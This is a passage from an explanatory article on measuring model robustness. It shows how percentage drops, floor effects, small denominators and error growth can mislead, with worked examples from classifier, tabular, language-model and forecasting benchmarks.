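The percentage drop is more useful when the value comes from correct answers, for example if a client pays for each correctly classified plot. A's owner would lose 6.25% of that income and B's owner 8.33%. Someone still choosing between the two models should look at the last row of the table, where A makes 2,000 fewer errors a month than B.

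These differences matter most for very reliable systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures the robustness of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools. Its robustness score is an agent's accuracy under disturbances, such as tool failures or reworded instructions, divided by its normal accuracy and capped at 1. If an agent's success rate falls from 99.9% to 99.0%, it scores 0.99, which looks nearly perfect, but it fails ten times as often. Rabanser and colleagues model their approach on fields such as aviation, where safety targets count failures. One target they cite is a single catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For an agent that handles payments or deletes files, growth in errors would be a sensible addition to their score.

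*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT guidelines for medical trials, recommends giving both absolute and relative effects, because a relative effect alone can exaggerate the importance of a change in a rare outcome. Shannin and Brumback most strongly recommend reporting the underlying risks. For a model's accuracy, that means giving the clean and shifted scores next to any percentage, so that readers with a different question can work out the answer.

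## When the clean score is close to zero

The percentage drop is calculated by dividing by the clean score, so it is undefined when that score is zero and erratic when it is just above zero. If a model's accuracy falls from 2% to 1%, its percentage drop is 50%, the same as for a fall from 80% to 40%. But on a test of 200 questions, the first fall is a loss of two correct answers and the second a loss of 80.

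The percentage drop in accuracy can't exceed 100%, but an improvement counts as a negative drop, which has no lower limit. A model whose accuracy rises from 1% on clean data to 100% on shifted data has a drop of −9,900%, and a lower clean score would allow an even more extreme figure.

Ackerman, Rabinovich and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Metric for Measuring the Robustness of Large Language Models*, object to PDR partly for this reason. A fall from 0.8 to 0.1 is a drop of 87.5%, while a rise from 0.1 to 0.8 is a drop of −700%. The two average −306%, which looks like a huge improvement even though the changes cancel out. They tested everyday variations in wording, such as typos, stray spaces and paraphrases, which can raise a model's score as well as lower it. Negative drops therefore matter more in their tests than in tests designed to lower the score.

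### Questions the model got wrong at first

Ackerman and colleagues define PDR for a single question. They compare the model's score on the original wording with its average score on several variants:

- If both scores are zero, PDR is 0.
- If the original score is zero and the variants' average is not, PDR is undefined.
- Otherwise, PDR is 1 − (variants' average / original score).

One of their questions is whether the derivative of a continuous function is always continuous. Llama 2 Chat, a language model from Meta, wrongly answered yes. It correctly answered two of the five variants, one without a question mark and one all in capitals. Its score therefore rose from 0 to 0.4, and its PDR on this question is undefined.

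Leaving out the undefined cases biases the average drop upward, because it removes improvements and keeps losses. Suppose a model gets 6 of 10 questions right both before and after a change in wording, but two right answers become wrong and two wrong answers become right. Of the six questions the model first got right, four have a drop of 0% and two have a drop of 100%. The two it got wrong both times count as 0%, and the two that improved are undefined. The average over the eight defined cases is 25%, even though accuracy has not changed. When each answer is either right or wrong, this average can never be negative, however much the model improves.

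The original PDR of Zhu and colleagues sums the scores before computing the drop, and it gives 0% in this example. It is safer than averaging PDR over questions because it is undefined only if the model gets nothing right on the whole clean test. A paper that does average over questions should state how it handled those where PDR is undefined.

### Low scores on a whole dataset

Adding up first doesn't help if the model does badly on the dataset as a whole. Ackerman and colleagues report that Google's language model Flan-UL2 fell from 0.15 to 0.14 on PopQA, a set of factual questions, and from 0.97 to 0.95 on BoolQ, a reading test with yes-or-no answers. The percentage drops are 6.7% and 2.1%, so the drop on PopQA looks three times as bad, although the model lost twice as many points on BoolQ.

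Rounding alone makes the PopQA figure unreliable. A published score of 0.15 could be rounded from anything between 0.145 and 0.155, and 0.14 from anything between 0.135 and 0.145. The true drop on PopQA could therefore be from 0% to 13%, while the drop on BoolQ must be between about 1% and 3%.

More recent models show the same pattern on hard tests. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put thousands of meaningless made-up words in front of exam questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 points from a clean accuracy of 81.2%, a percentage drop of 2.6%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, it lost only 1.5 points, but its clean accuracy was 11.5%, so the percentage drop was 13%.

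Points lost can mislead in the opposite direction. GPT-4.1 scored 3.8% on Humanity's Last Exam and lost 0.2 points. Zhang and colleagues warn that small changes at such a low accuracy may only mean the model had few points to lose.

Zhu and colleagues got a more extreme result when they took the altered instructions that had done the most damage to one model and tried them on others. For one type of attack, instructions built against T5 gave Vicuna, an open chat model, an average drop of −139%, with a standard deviation of 567 percentage points. Taken literally, this average means that the instructions more than doubled Vicuna's accuracy.

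A few clean scores near zero probably explain most of this. Vicuna's clean accuracy was low and varied widely with the wording of the instructions. On SST-2, which asks whether a sentence is positive or negative, its clean accuracy averaged 21%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. If one set of instructions had a clean accuracy of 2% and the altered version reached 50%, the drop would be −2,400%. That would cancel out drops of 100% on 24 other sets.

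### The uncertainty of one percentage drop

Even a correctly calculated drop can be mostly noise if it is based on only a few right answers. Zhu and colleagues tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on samples of 200 items for several tasks. Suppose that, with samples of that size, a model gets 8 clean items right and 4 of 200 different items right under the shift. Its drop is 50%, the same as that of a model that falls from 160 right answers to 80.

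A common way to calculate a 95% interval uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two scores. If the model gets *x* of *n* clean items and *y* of *m* shifted items right, then:

standard error of ln(shifted score / clean score) = √(1/*x* − 1/*n* + 1/*y* − 1/*m*)

For the first model, this is √(1/8 − 1/200 + 1/4 − 1/200) = 0.604. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 1.184, and *e* to that power is 3.27. The ratio of the scores is 0.5, so its limits are 0.5 / 3.27 = 0.15 and 0.5 × 3.27 = 1.63. Subtracting each from 1 gives a drop between −63% and 85%, so the model's accuracy may have risen by as much as 63% or fallen by as much as 85%. For the second model, the same calculation gives a drop between 40% and 58%.

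*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) describes two other methods. Fieller's method includes in the interval every ratio *r* for which the shifted score minus *r* times the clean score is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The Taylor method, also called the delta method, treats the ratio as if it changed linearly with each score, so its interval is symmetrical around the estimate.

| Method | 8 right answers to 4 | 160 right answers to 80 |
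|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | −63% to 85% | 40% to 58% |
| Fieller | −84% to 99% | 41% to 59% |
| Taylor | −9% to 109% | 41% to 59% |

The three methods agree when the clean score is high. When it is low, the Taylor interval includes drops above 100%, which are impossible for accuracy, and wrongly excludes large improvements. All three methods rely on approximations that are rough with so few correct answers, but the log ratio and Fieller's method at least show that the result is very uncertain.

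If the clean score is statistically indistinguishable from zero, Fieller's method gives no finite interval. On a 200-item test, this happens when the model gets three or fewer items right. Franz points out that the data then leave the ratio almost unconstrained, and that any method that always gives finite limits can be badly overconfident. If you report only the drops that have finite intervals, those intervals may contain the true value much less than 95% of the time.

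The log-ratio formula above assumes that the two tests use different items. Many robustness tests alter the same items, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together, and the formula usually gives too wide an interval. Fieller's method can account for this correlation. Resampling the items many times can too, if each item's clean and shifted results are kept together, though Franz warns that ordinary resampling also fails when the denominator is close to zero.

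### Scores that can be zero or negative

Accuracy is rarely exactly zero on a large test, but some other scores are close to zero for any model that has learned nothing useful. R², a common score for models that predict numbers, compares a model's squared errors with those from always predicting the mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model that does only as well as the mean, and negative for one that does worse. Cohen's kappa measures agreement with the right answers beyond what chance would produce. Matthews correlation measures how closely predicted and true classes go together, from −1 to 1. Both are zero when a model does no better than chance.

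A negative clean score reverses the sign of the percentage drop, so a loss looks like a gain.

| Clean R² | Shifted R² | Change | Calculated drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40 | Worse | 20% |
| 0.20 | −0.10 | Worse | 150% |
| −0.10 | −0.30 | Worse | −200% |
| −0.10 | 0.20 | Better | 300% |

Dividing by the absolute value of the clean score would correct the signs, but the sizes of the percentages would still mean little. A fall of 0.20 is a 200% drop from −0.10 and a 2,000% drop from −0.01. With R², it is better to compare the errors directly, although percentage growth in error has a similar weakness when the clean error is tiny.

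When the clean kappa is close to zero, a small percentage drop in accuracy can come with a large percentage drop in kappa. In a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of each answer, kappa is 2 × accuracy − 1. If accuracy falls 3 points from 55% to 52%, it drops by 5.5%, but kappa falls from 0.10 to 0.04, a drop of 60%. If accuracy falls the same 3 points from 90% to 87%, it drops by 3.3% and kappa drops by 7.5%.

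*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) avoids the problem by plotting the scores themselves rather than percentage drops. It tests a language model that grades students' answers, and shows accuracy, kappa and a rank correlation side by side for each kind of disturbance. Readers can see that replacing words with synonyms did the most harm, and whether kappa was close to zero to begin with.

### Small denominators inside normalised scores

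A normalised score can have a small denominator even when the clean score is high. In the relative corruption error of Hendrycks and Dietterich, the denominator is the number of points that AlexNet loses under the same corruption. That number is small for JPEG compression, where SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, scores 229, by far its worst result among the 15 corruptions.

AlexNet's error rate rose from 43.5% on clean images to 60.7% on compressed ones, so the denominator of the relative score for compression is only 17.2 points. SqueezeNet's published scores imply that its error rate rose by about 39 points on compressed images. Its error rate rose more with Gaussian noise, by about 53 points, but AlexNet's rose by 45, so SqueezeNet's relative score for noise is only 118.

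The 229 is a fair comparison with AlexNet, since JPEG compression hurt SqueezeNet much more than it hurt AlexNet, but it doesn't mean that compression hurts SqueezeNet more than noise does. The JPEG figure also raises SqueezeNet's average over all the corruptions from about 110 to 117.9.

Subtracting chance accuracy creates a small denominator in a different way. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed all the nouns from pairs of sentences and tested whether models could still tell if the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They report the share of above-chance performance that each model keeps:

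share kept = (shifted score − chance) / (clean score − chance) × 100

Chance is 33.3% on this task, so a clean accuracy of 35% would make the denominator less than 2 points. The share is also negative whenever the shifted accuracy is below chance.

Mistral Large 3 had a clean accuracy of 80.7% on MNLI and kept 36% of its above-chance accuracy. On ANLI, a harder dataset, its clean accuracy was 63.6% and it kept 23%. These figures imply that it lost about 30 percentage points on MNLI but only about 23 on ANLI. It kept a smaller share on ANLI because it had less above-chance accuracy to start with.

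Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found that nearly all their models kept a much smaller share of their clean score on ANLI than on MNLI. The smaller denominator on ANLI explains only part of this. GPT-4o, for example, also lost more points on ANLI, roughly 28 compared with 21 on MNLI.

### What the usual repairs distort

One fix is to add a constant to the denominator so that it can't be zero, but the result then depends on the units. Suppose accuracy falls from 2% to 1% and the constant is 1. With accuracy in percent, the drop is 1 / (2 + 1), or 33%. With accuracy as a proportion, it is 0.01 / (0.02 + 1), or about 1%.

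Economists have the same problem when they add 1 to earnings before taking logarithms, which they do because some people earn nothing. *Logs with zeros?* (2022) proves that if a treatment affects whether people earn anything, a change of units can give the supposed percentage effect any size. A very small constant doesn't help because, as *Dealing with Logs and Zeros in Regression Models* (2022) explains, it puts most of the weight on whether the outcome is zero. For a model whose score rises from 0% to 5%, a constant of 1 point gives a drop of −500%, and a constant of 0.01 points gives −50,000%.

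Capping the drop by counting improvements as zero, as *TESTNAV* does, removes the extreme values but can make noise look like harm. Suppose a model's true accuracy is about 3% with or without the shift. By chance, its score rises from 2% to 4% under the shift on one dataset and falls from 4% to 2% on another. The drops are −100% and 50%, which average −25%, suggesting that the shift helped. With capping, the average becomes 25%, suggesting that the shift hurt, even though it had no effect.

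Leaving out every item that the model failed on clean data has a similar effect. In *XYEval*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents plausible but wrong advice and calculated the change in score on all tasks and on only those the agent had solved without the advice. On 200 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, Gemini 3.7 Flash improved from 61.5% to 63.0% with the advice, a drop of −2.4%. On the tasks it had solved without the advice, the drop was 6.5%. These percentages imply that it solved 123 tasks without the advice, and that with the advice it failed 8 of those and solved 11 new ones. For Claude Opus 4.8 on Humanity's Last Exam, the same exclusion raised the drop from 8.7% to 24.9%.

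The figure for solved tasks is useful as the share of right answers lost, but Wu and colleagues go too far in treating it as purely the effect of bad advice, because agents' results vary from run to run. An agent that solves each task 80% of the time would fail a fifth of the tasks it had just solved if it tried them again, even with no advice. Repeating the clean test would show how much of the drop is due to this variation.

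Zhang and colleagues made this kind of correction by running each question 20 times without the meaningless words to estimate how much change chance alone would produce. After the correction, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's accuracy on individual MMLU-Pro questions still moved by an average of 4.8 points, up or down, while its overall accuracy rose by only 0.2 points. Excluding the questions it first got wrong would hide many of the gains that offset the losses.

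The remaining fix is to require a minimum clean score. Zhu and colleagues dropped several models that did badly on clean data, including Dolly, which scored 0.53% on judging whether two questions mean the same thing. That was sensible, but they kept Vicuna, which averaged 12.9% on MNLI, well below the 33% expected from guessing. A better minimum would be some way above the floor score, the score of a predictor that ignores its inputs.

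Setting a minimum clean score also removes the tests on which a model is weakest. A model that only just passes may have been lucky on the clean test, so its score will tend to fall even without a shift. Researchers can limit both problems by choosing the minimum before they see the shifted scores and by comparing models only on datasets where all of them pass. For the other datasets, they can leave the percentage blank and report the clean and shifted scores, the points lost and the number of items. Ackerman and colleagues suggest replacing PDR with Cohen's h, which is defined even when the clean score is zero.

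## When models start from very different accuracies

A model's clean accuracy can be well above zero but only slightly above what guessing would score, which leaves it little room to fall. If a yes-or-no task has equal numbers of each answer, guessing scores 50%. A model that falls from 90% to 50% has a percentage drop of 44%, while one that falls from 55% to 50% has a drop of only 9%. Both end up no better than guessing, but the weaker model looks nearly five times as robust. A model that ignores its inputs has a drop of zero when only the inputs change.

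This is the floor effect. The floor score for accuracy is usually the share of the commonest class, since always naming that class takes no skill. If a model can fall no further than the floor, its percentage drop has a maximum:

largest drop = (clean score − floor score) / clean score × 100

The maximum depends on the model's clean accuracy and on the number of classes, which are of equal size in this table.

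| Clean accuracy | Largest drop, 2 classes | Largest drop, 4 classes | Largest drop, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 72% | 89% |
| 75% | 33% | 67% | 87% |
| 55% | 9% | 55% | 82% |

The floor hardly affects a comparison between these models when there are ten classes, but it can dominate the comparison when there are two. Unequal class sizes raise the floor further. If 90% of forest plots are healthy, a 5.3% drop from 95% accuracy leaves a model no better than always answering "healthy".

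The percentage drop is the product of two quantities:

percentage drop = share of above-floor accuracy lost × largest drop

In the two-class task, a model that falls from 90% to 80% loses 10 of its 40 points above the 50% floor, or 25%. Its percentage drop is 11.1%, a quarter of the 44.4% drop it would have if it fell to the floor. A model that falls from 55% to 53% loses 2 of its 5 points above the floor, or 40%, but its percentage drop is only 3.6%. Judged by percentage drop, the second model looks about three times as robust as the first, even though it lost a larger share of its advantage over guessing.

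### Small drops and poor models

The floor effect probably helps explain why NODE's average drop on the yes-or-no tasks in *TabFSBench* was smaller than CatBoost's (0.9% against 3.5%), although CatBoost was far more accurate. In one of the datasets, Electricity, the task is to predict whether the price of power will rise or fall, and always guessing the more common answer is right 57.2% of the time. NODE's clean accuracy there was 63.3%, only 6.1 points above that floor, while CatBoost's was 88.0%, or 30.8 points above it. If both models fell to the floor, NODE's accuracy would drop by 9.6% and CatBoost's by 35%.

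On the tasks with more than two classes, GrowNet, which builds its predictions from a sequence of small neural networks, has the smallest drop when every column is missing. But it ranks last in accuracy at every level up to 60% of columns missing. Choosing a model by its drop at the 100% level would therefore mean choosing the least accurate one for most realistic sensor failures.

A large drop can also reflect a real weakness. ModernNCA, which bases its predictions on similar rows in the training data, ranked best on clean data. With 20% of the columns missing, it lost 16.1% of its accuracy and fell to 22nd. A high starting accuracy gives a model more to lose, but it can't explain that fall in rank, because if every model lost the same share of its above-floor accuracy, their order on each dataset would stay the same.

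Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that robustness to missing columns can come "at the expense of closed environment performance", meaning performance with all the columns present. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues found that training methods for making tabular models robust across different groups could narrow the gap between clean and shifted accuracy, but also reduced clean accuracy.

A model can have a smaller percentage drop just because it is less accurate on clean data. Suppose an ordinary model falls from 90% accuracy on clean data to 72% on shifted data, a drop of 20%. A version with robustness training falls from 80% to 72%, a drop of 10%. The training halved the percentage drop, but it lowered accuracy on clean data and did not improve it on shifted data.

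Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss of clean accuracy for 186 image classifiers with adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist small changes designed to cause wrong answers. Their average clean accuracy was 7.7 to 29.5 points lower than the best ordinary classifier's, depending on the dataset and the kind of attack. Part of the gap came from differences in network design, but where Bunzel could compare models with the same design, the average gap was still 4.0 to 14.0 points.

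On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the 38 robust models averaged 66.6% on clean images and 32.1% under attack, a 52% drop from their own clean accuracy. The best ordinary model scored 96.1% on clean images, and the robust models' average under attack was 67% lower than that. Bunzel recommends reporting the gap to an ordinary model alongside every robustness result, because papers on robust models rarely include it.

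### What removing every column measures

When every column is missing, a model gives the same answer for every row, so its accuracy is the share of rows where that answer is right.

If several models always predict the most common class on the shifted data, each has lost 100% of its above-floor accuracy. Each model's percentage drop is then the largest possible and depends only on its clean accuracy. Ranking these models by percentage drop reverses their ranking on clean data, so the most accurate model looks the least robust.

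The Electricity results mostly fit this account. With no columns left, 22 of the 24 models have a ROC-AUC of about 0.5, and their accuracies depend on which class they predicted in each of three training runs. Always predicting the more common class gives an accuracy of 57.2%, and always predicting the rarer one gives 42.8%. A model that predicted the more common class in two of the three runs averages (2 × 57.2 + 42.8) / 3 = 52.4%.

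NODE ended at 57.2%, a drop of 9.6%. CatBoost ended at 42.6%, about the accuracy of always predicting the rarer class, so its drop was 51.6%. If it had predicted the more common class instead, its drop would have been 35.0%. The two models' drops differ by 42 points, of which about 25 come from CatBoost's higher starting accuracy and 17 from the class it happened to predict for a blank row. Neither part helps much in predicting what happens when a sensor fails.

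TabLLM and UniPredict are exceptions here, as on the heart data, with ROC-AUCs of 0.84 and 0.80. Tree-based models also stayed above the floor on the nomao dataset. The 100% level is still best left out of any robustness ranking.

### Correcting for the floor

To put models with different starting points on the same scale, the formula that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used can take the floor score in place of chance:

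share kept = (shifted score − floor score) / (clean score − floor score) × 100

On the two-class task, it gives both of the models that fell to guessing the same result.

| Accuracy | Points lost | Percentage drop | Share of above-floor accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 50% | 40 | 44.4% | 0% |
| 55% to 50% | 5 | 9.1% | 0% |
| 90% to 80% | 10 | 11.1% | 75% |
| 55% to 53% | 2 | 3.6% | 60% |
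| 50% to 50% | 0 | 0% | undefined |

The case in the last row occurs in practice. On Credit, another of the yes-or-no datasets in *TabFSBench*, five models score 69.5% however many columns are missing. They seem to be predicting the more common class every time, yet their percentage drop of zero looks like perfect robustness. The corrected formula divides zero by zero, so its result is undefined and doesn't make these models look robust.

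When a model starts below the floor, the denominator is negative, so larger values mean worse performance. With a floor of 70%, a model that falls from 60% to 50% appears to keep 200% of its above-floor accuracy, while one that rises from 60% to 65% appears to keep 50%. TabNet started below the floor on Credit, and its accuracy "improved" by 32% as columns were removed.

The result is also hard to interpret if the shifted score is below the floor. On Electricity, CatBoost falls to 42.6%, so its share kept is −47%. NODE's share kept is 0%, even though a blank row gives both models equally little information. ROC-AUC avoids this problem because any constant prediction scores 0.5.

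Finally, the floor can change. In the earlier forest example, the share of healthy plots fell from 80% to 40%, and accuracy fell from 88% to 74%. The floor, set by the share of plots in the most common class, fell from 80% to 60%. The share kept is −75% if we use the old floor for both periods and 175% if we use each period's own floor. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on each class (here 95% and 60%), works better. It is 77.5% in both periods, with a floor of 50%, so the share kept is 100%.

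Another option is to report quality and stability separately. *ControlledShifts* (Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict where road users will move, because "a weak predictor can degrade little simply because it had little to lose". Its quality score compares a model's errors with those of a naive predictor that uses no information about the map or other road users. Its stability score compares the model's errors with those it makes when the training and test scenes come from a random split. A score of 1 means the model matches the reference, and higher is better.

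In one test, models were trained on scenes with relatively few irrelevant road users, then tested on the 15% of scenes with the most, after those road users were removed from the data. The errors below measure the distance between the best predicted end point and the true one, with a penalty for low confidence in that prediction.

| Model | Error on familiar scenes | Error under shift | Growth in error | Quality | Stability |
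|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive predictor | 12.02 | 13.40 | 11% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| SceneTransformer | 4.88 | 6.02 | 23% | 1.85 | 0.92 |
| AutoBot | 3.32 | 4.04 | 22% | 2.46 | 0.82 |
| MTR | 3.75 | 4.55 | 21% | 2.51 | 0.99 |
| Wayformer | 2.90 | 3.49 | 20% | 3.10 | 0.92 |

The naive predictor has the smallest percentage growth in error and the second-best stability, but by far the largest errors. Its error grew by about 1.4, more than any other model's, so "little to lose" doesn't quite describe it. The percentage is small because the starting error was so large. The model's weakness is obvious from its quality score.

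### When the choice of measure matters little

When both models start above the floor and the one with higher clean accuracy loses fewer points, that model also has the higher shifted score and the smaller percentage drop, and it keeps a larger share of its above-floor accuracy. Only the relative growth in errors can favour the other model. Among image classifiers, the more accurate model may often lose fewer points. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests classifiers on gradually increasing changes such as snow or a cartoon style, found that larger models had smaller accuracy drops on average.

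The measures also tend to agree when models have similar clean accuracies. If two models start at 82% and 80%, points lost and percentage drop can disagree about which is more robust only when the stronger model loses between 1 and 1.025 times as many points as the weaker one. If they start at 90% and 55%, that range widens to between 1 and 1.64 times. With a floor of 50%, if the stronger model loses between 1.64 and 8 times as many points, the weaker model looks more robust by percentage drop, while the stronger one looks more robust by the share of above-floor accuracy kept.

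Clean accuracy may already be a good guide to which model will be most accurate under a shift. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) compared 13 image models and found a rank correlation of 0.99 between their clean accuracy and their accuracy on kinds of corruption held back for testing. But even a perfect rank correlation doesn't determine the order of the percentage drops. If three models fall from 90% to 72%, from 70% to 60% and from 55% to 50%, their accuracies stay in the same order, but their drops are 20%, 14% and 9%, so the least accurate model appears the most robust.

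*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* makes the broadest case for worrying less about the measure. The study tested nine open-weight language models on 100 questions from each of six datasets, under 24 combinations of changes such as paraphrases, random characters and different numbers of worked examples. Its main measure of robustness was the share of questions to which a model gave the same answer all 24 times. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in that share. The study also measured robustness with PDR and the standard deviation of the scores, and reports that all its robustness measures "yielded similar trends".

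This is good evidence that models become more consistent on tasks they have mastered, at least under light changes to their instructions, but weaker evidence that the choice of measure doesn't matter when comparing models. The PDR result averages over all nine models and ranks the datasets from most robust (IMDB film reviews) to least (GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions), so it doesn't show whether PDR would rank the models in the same order as the other measures. The models also start close together on the easier datasets, with accuracies of 95% to 97% on IMDB. The printed PDR formula also inverts the ratio of the two scores, though this may only be a misprint.

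Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee similar robustness either. On BoolQ, the reading test, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b had accuracies within a percentage point of each other, but the larger model gave consistent answers to 78% of the questions and the smaller one to 56%.

The paper's supporting data also show a clear floor effect. They include results for 14 language models from an earlier benchmark, ToRR, which calculates robustness as 1 minus the average range of a model's scores on each question. On FinQA, which asks questions about financial reports, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, 47%, and a robustness score of 0.59. Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of only 4% but the highest robustness score, 0.63, because it got many questions wrong every time and ToRR counts such questions as perfectly robust.

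## Regression: percentage growth in error

For scores such as RMSE, which rise as predictions get worse, the counterpart of the percentage drop is the percentage growth in error:

percentage growth in error = (shifted error − clean error) / clean error × 100

The formula is the percentage drop with the sign changed, but it penalizes good models much more because it divides by the starting error, which is lower for a better model. For classifiers, the percentage drop divides by the starting accuracy, which is higher for a better model. If two regression models' errors both rise by 2, the growth is 20% for the one that started at 10 and 100% for the one that started at 2.

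### No upper limit

A classifier can't lose more than 100% of its accuracy, but a regression error has no upper limit. Cheng and colleagues tested the language model Llama 3 8B on Bike, a dataset for predicting hourly bicycle rentals. Its RMSE was 112 with all nine columns. With two random columns missing, it was 2,887, an increase of 2,483%, but with three missing it was 149, an increase of only 33%. RMSE squares each error before averaging, so a few very large errors could have caused the spike. The other 19 models averaged an RMSE of 162 with two columns missing, and including Llama raises that average to 299.

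An error can't fall by more than 100%, but it can grow by more than that. If a model's RMSE doubles on one dataset and halves on another, the average growth is 25%, even though the logarithms of the two ratios sum to zero.

Percentage growth can mislead when the clean error is small, even if no value is extreme. Navarro and colleagues tested five predictors on held-out driving scenes that call for the most anticipation of danger. They measured collision rate as how often a model's predicted path came within 25 centimetres of another road user's actual path. AutoBot's collision rate grew by 45%, from 2.2% to 3.2%, the largest growth of the five. Wayformer's grew by 27%, from 5.2% to 6.6%. AutoBot still had the lowest rate under the shift, and Navarro and colleagues conclude that relative degradation alone can be misleading about reliability.

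### RMSE or MSE

Some papers report mean squared error (MSE), which is the square of RMSE. The choice changes the growth figure a great deal. With growth written as a proportion:

growth in MSE = (1 + growth in RMSE)² − 1

If RMSE doubles, it grows by 100% and MSE grows by 300%. A 25% growth in RMSE is a 56% growth in MSE.

On a single dataset, percentage growth in RMSE and percentage growth in MSE put the models in the same order, but their averages over several datasets can give different orders. Suppose model A's RMSE grows by 50% on each of two datasets, while model B's grows by 0% on one and 90% on the other. B looks more robust, with average growth of 45% against A's 50%. In MSE, A's growth is 125% on both datasets and B's is 0% and 261%, so A looks more robust, with average growth of 125% against B's 130.5%.

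### The most accurate model with the largest growth

The regression results in *TabFSBench* show that a model's percentage growth in error can be a poor guide to its accuracy. Twenty of the benchmark's models support regression, and the table shows results for two of them as random columns go missing. The ranks are by RMSE, with 1 the most accurate.

| Columns missing | CatBoost, growth in RMSE | CatBoost, rank | TabTransformer, growth in RMSE | TabTransformer, rank |
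|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1 | – | 19 |
| 20% | 25.0% | 1 | 0.1% | 17 |
| 40% | 64.2% | 1 | 0.2% | 18 |
| 60% | 91.6% | 1 | 0.2% | 18 |
| 80% | 134.5% | 2 | 0.3% | 18 |
| 100% | 166.9% | 6 | 0.6% | 13 |

CatBoost has the largest percentage growth in error of all 20 models at every level. TabTransformer, a neural network, has the smallest from 40% onwards. A reader who chose the model with the smallest growth would pick one of the least accurate models for any realistic number of failed sensors.

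The exact averages are slightly doubtful because the paper prints the same figures for Laptop, a dataset of computer prices, under random removal as under removing the least relevant columns first. This is probably a copying error, but the gap between the two models is far too large for such an error to explain.

### Growth when a model falls back to the mean

The clean R² determines how much a model's error grows if the shift wipes out everything it has learned. The standard deviation of the target, σ, measures how widely the true values spread around their mean. It is also the RMSE of always predicting that mean, so:

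R² = 1 − (RMSE / σ)²

Rearranging gives a clean RMSE of σ√(1 − R²). If the model ends up predicting the mean for every row, its RMSE rises to σ, and the growth as a proportion is:

σ / (σ√(1 − R²)) − 1 = 1/√(1 − R²) − 1

| Clean R² | Growth in RMSE | Growth in MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5% | 11% |
| 0.50 | 41% | 100% |
| 0.90 | 216% | 900% |
| 0.99 | 900% | 9,900% |

After the shift, all four models make the same predictions and have the same error. Their percentage growth in error differs only because their errors before the shift differed. The formula assumes a shift that leaves the true values unchanged, such as a missing column.

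The results with every column missing provide a check, because several neural networks then reach almost the same RMSE within each dataset, presumably the RMSE of predicting the mean. The table uses this value as σ.

| Dataset and target | σ | CatBoost, clean RMSE | CatBoost, clean R² | Growth if it predicts the mean | Actual growth | TabTransformer, clean RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike, hourly rentals | 180 | 135 | 0.44 | 33% | 35% | 180 |
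| Abalone, age of shellfish | 3.12 | 2.12 | 0.54 | 47% | 54% | 3.17 |
| Laptop, price | 718 | 255.1 | 0.87 | 181% | 186% | 710 |
| Concrete, strength | 17.12 | 3.94 | 0.95 | 335% | 428% | 17.70 |

CatBoost's error grows by 35% to 428%, and the growth is mostly larger for targets it predicted better on clean data. TabTransformer's clean RMSE is within 4% of σ on all four datasets. It had learned almost nothing, so the missing columns could hardly increase its error.

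If error grows by more than the figure in the fifth column, the model has become worse than always predicting the mean. This can happen because a model's prediction for a blank row can differ from the mean target. On Concrete, CatBoost's prediction for the blank row seems to be about 12 megapascals from the mean strength.

Large growth can also indicate a real weakness well before every column is missing. With half of Abalone's eight columns missing, CatBoost's RMSE grows 59% to 3.38, which is worse than predicting the mean and worse than TabTransformer's 3.17. FT-Transformer, another neural network, is the most accurate of the 20 models at that level. Its RMSE grows only 3%, from 2.61 to 2.68, and this small growth leaves it with a low error because it also started well below σ.

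### TS-Fault and the fragile forecasters

In *TS-Fault*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) go further, using relative growth in error to argue that forecasters with better clean accuracy tend to be less robust. Choosing by clean accuracy can therefore, they argue, be worse than choosing at random when severe faults are common.

Zhao and colleagues tested 21 forecasters on six datasets covering electricity and weather. The forecasters range from simple rules to foundation models, which are large networks that others have already trained on many time series. Each forecaster reads 336 past values and predicts the next 96. It does this twice for each test window, once with clean past values and once with a simulated fault in them, and both forecasts are scored against the same true future. Because both errors come from the same test windows, a difference between them can't come from one set of windows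 being harder.

Applying four kinds of fault at five levels of severity to the six datasets gives 120 combinations, each with 20 pairs of windows. The faults fall in the parts of the history that matter most to a forecast, such as a change in trend or a stretch whose removal alters the prediction.

| Fault | What happens to the past values | Median growth in MSE | Correlation of clean and faulted ranks |
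|---|---|---|---|
| Time-warped shock | A brief spike or shift, displaced in time | about 4% | 0.93 |
| Dependency fracture | Series that normally move together stop doing so | about 0.1% | 0.95 |
| Regime-transition missingness | The trend or cycle changes while blocks of readings go missing | about 18,000% | 0.03 |
| Cascading failure | A faulty sensor corrupts the series that depend on it | about 1,400% | 0.06 |

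For their main result, Zhao and colleagues ranked the forecasters by mean clean MSE and again by median percentage growth in MSE. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.544. The table shows six of the forecasters. Naive repeats the last observed value.

| Forecaster | Clean MSE | Clean rank | Faulted MSE | Rise in MSE | Mean ratio, faulted to clean | Robustness rank |
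|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-BEATS | 0.449 | 1 | 21.6 | 21.1 | 55 | 7 |
| TimesFM | 0.516 | 2 | 162.7 | 162.2 | 555 | 18 |
| iTransformer | 0.529 | 3 | 83.2 | 82.6 | 272 | 21 |
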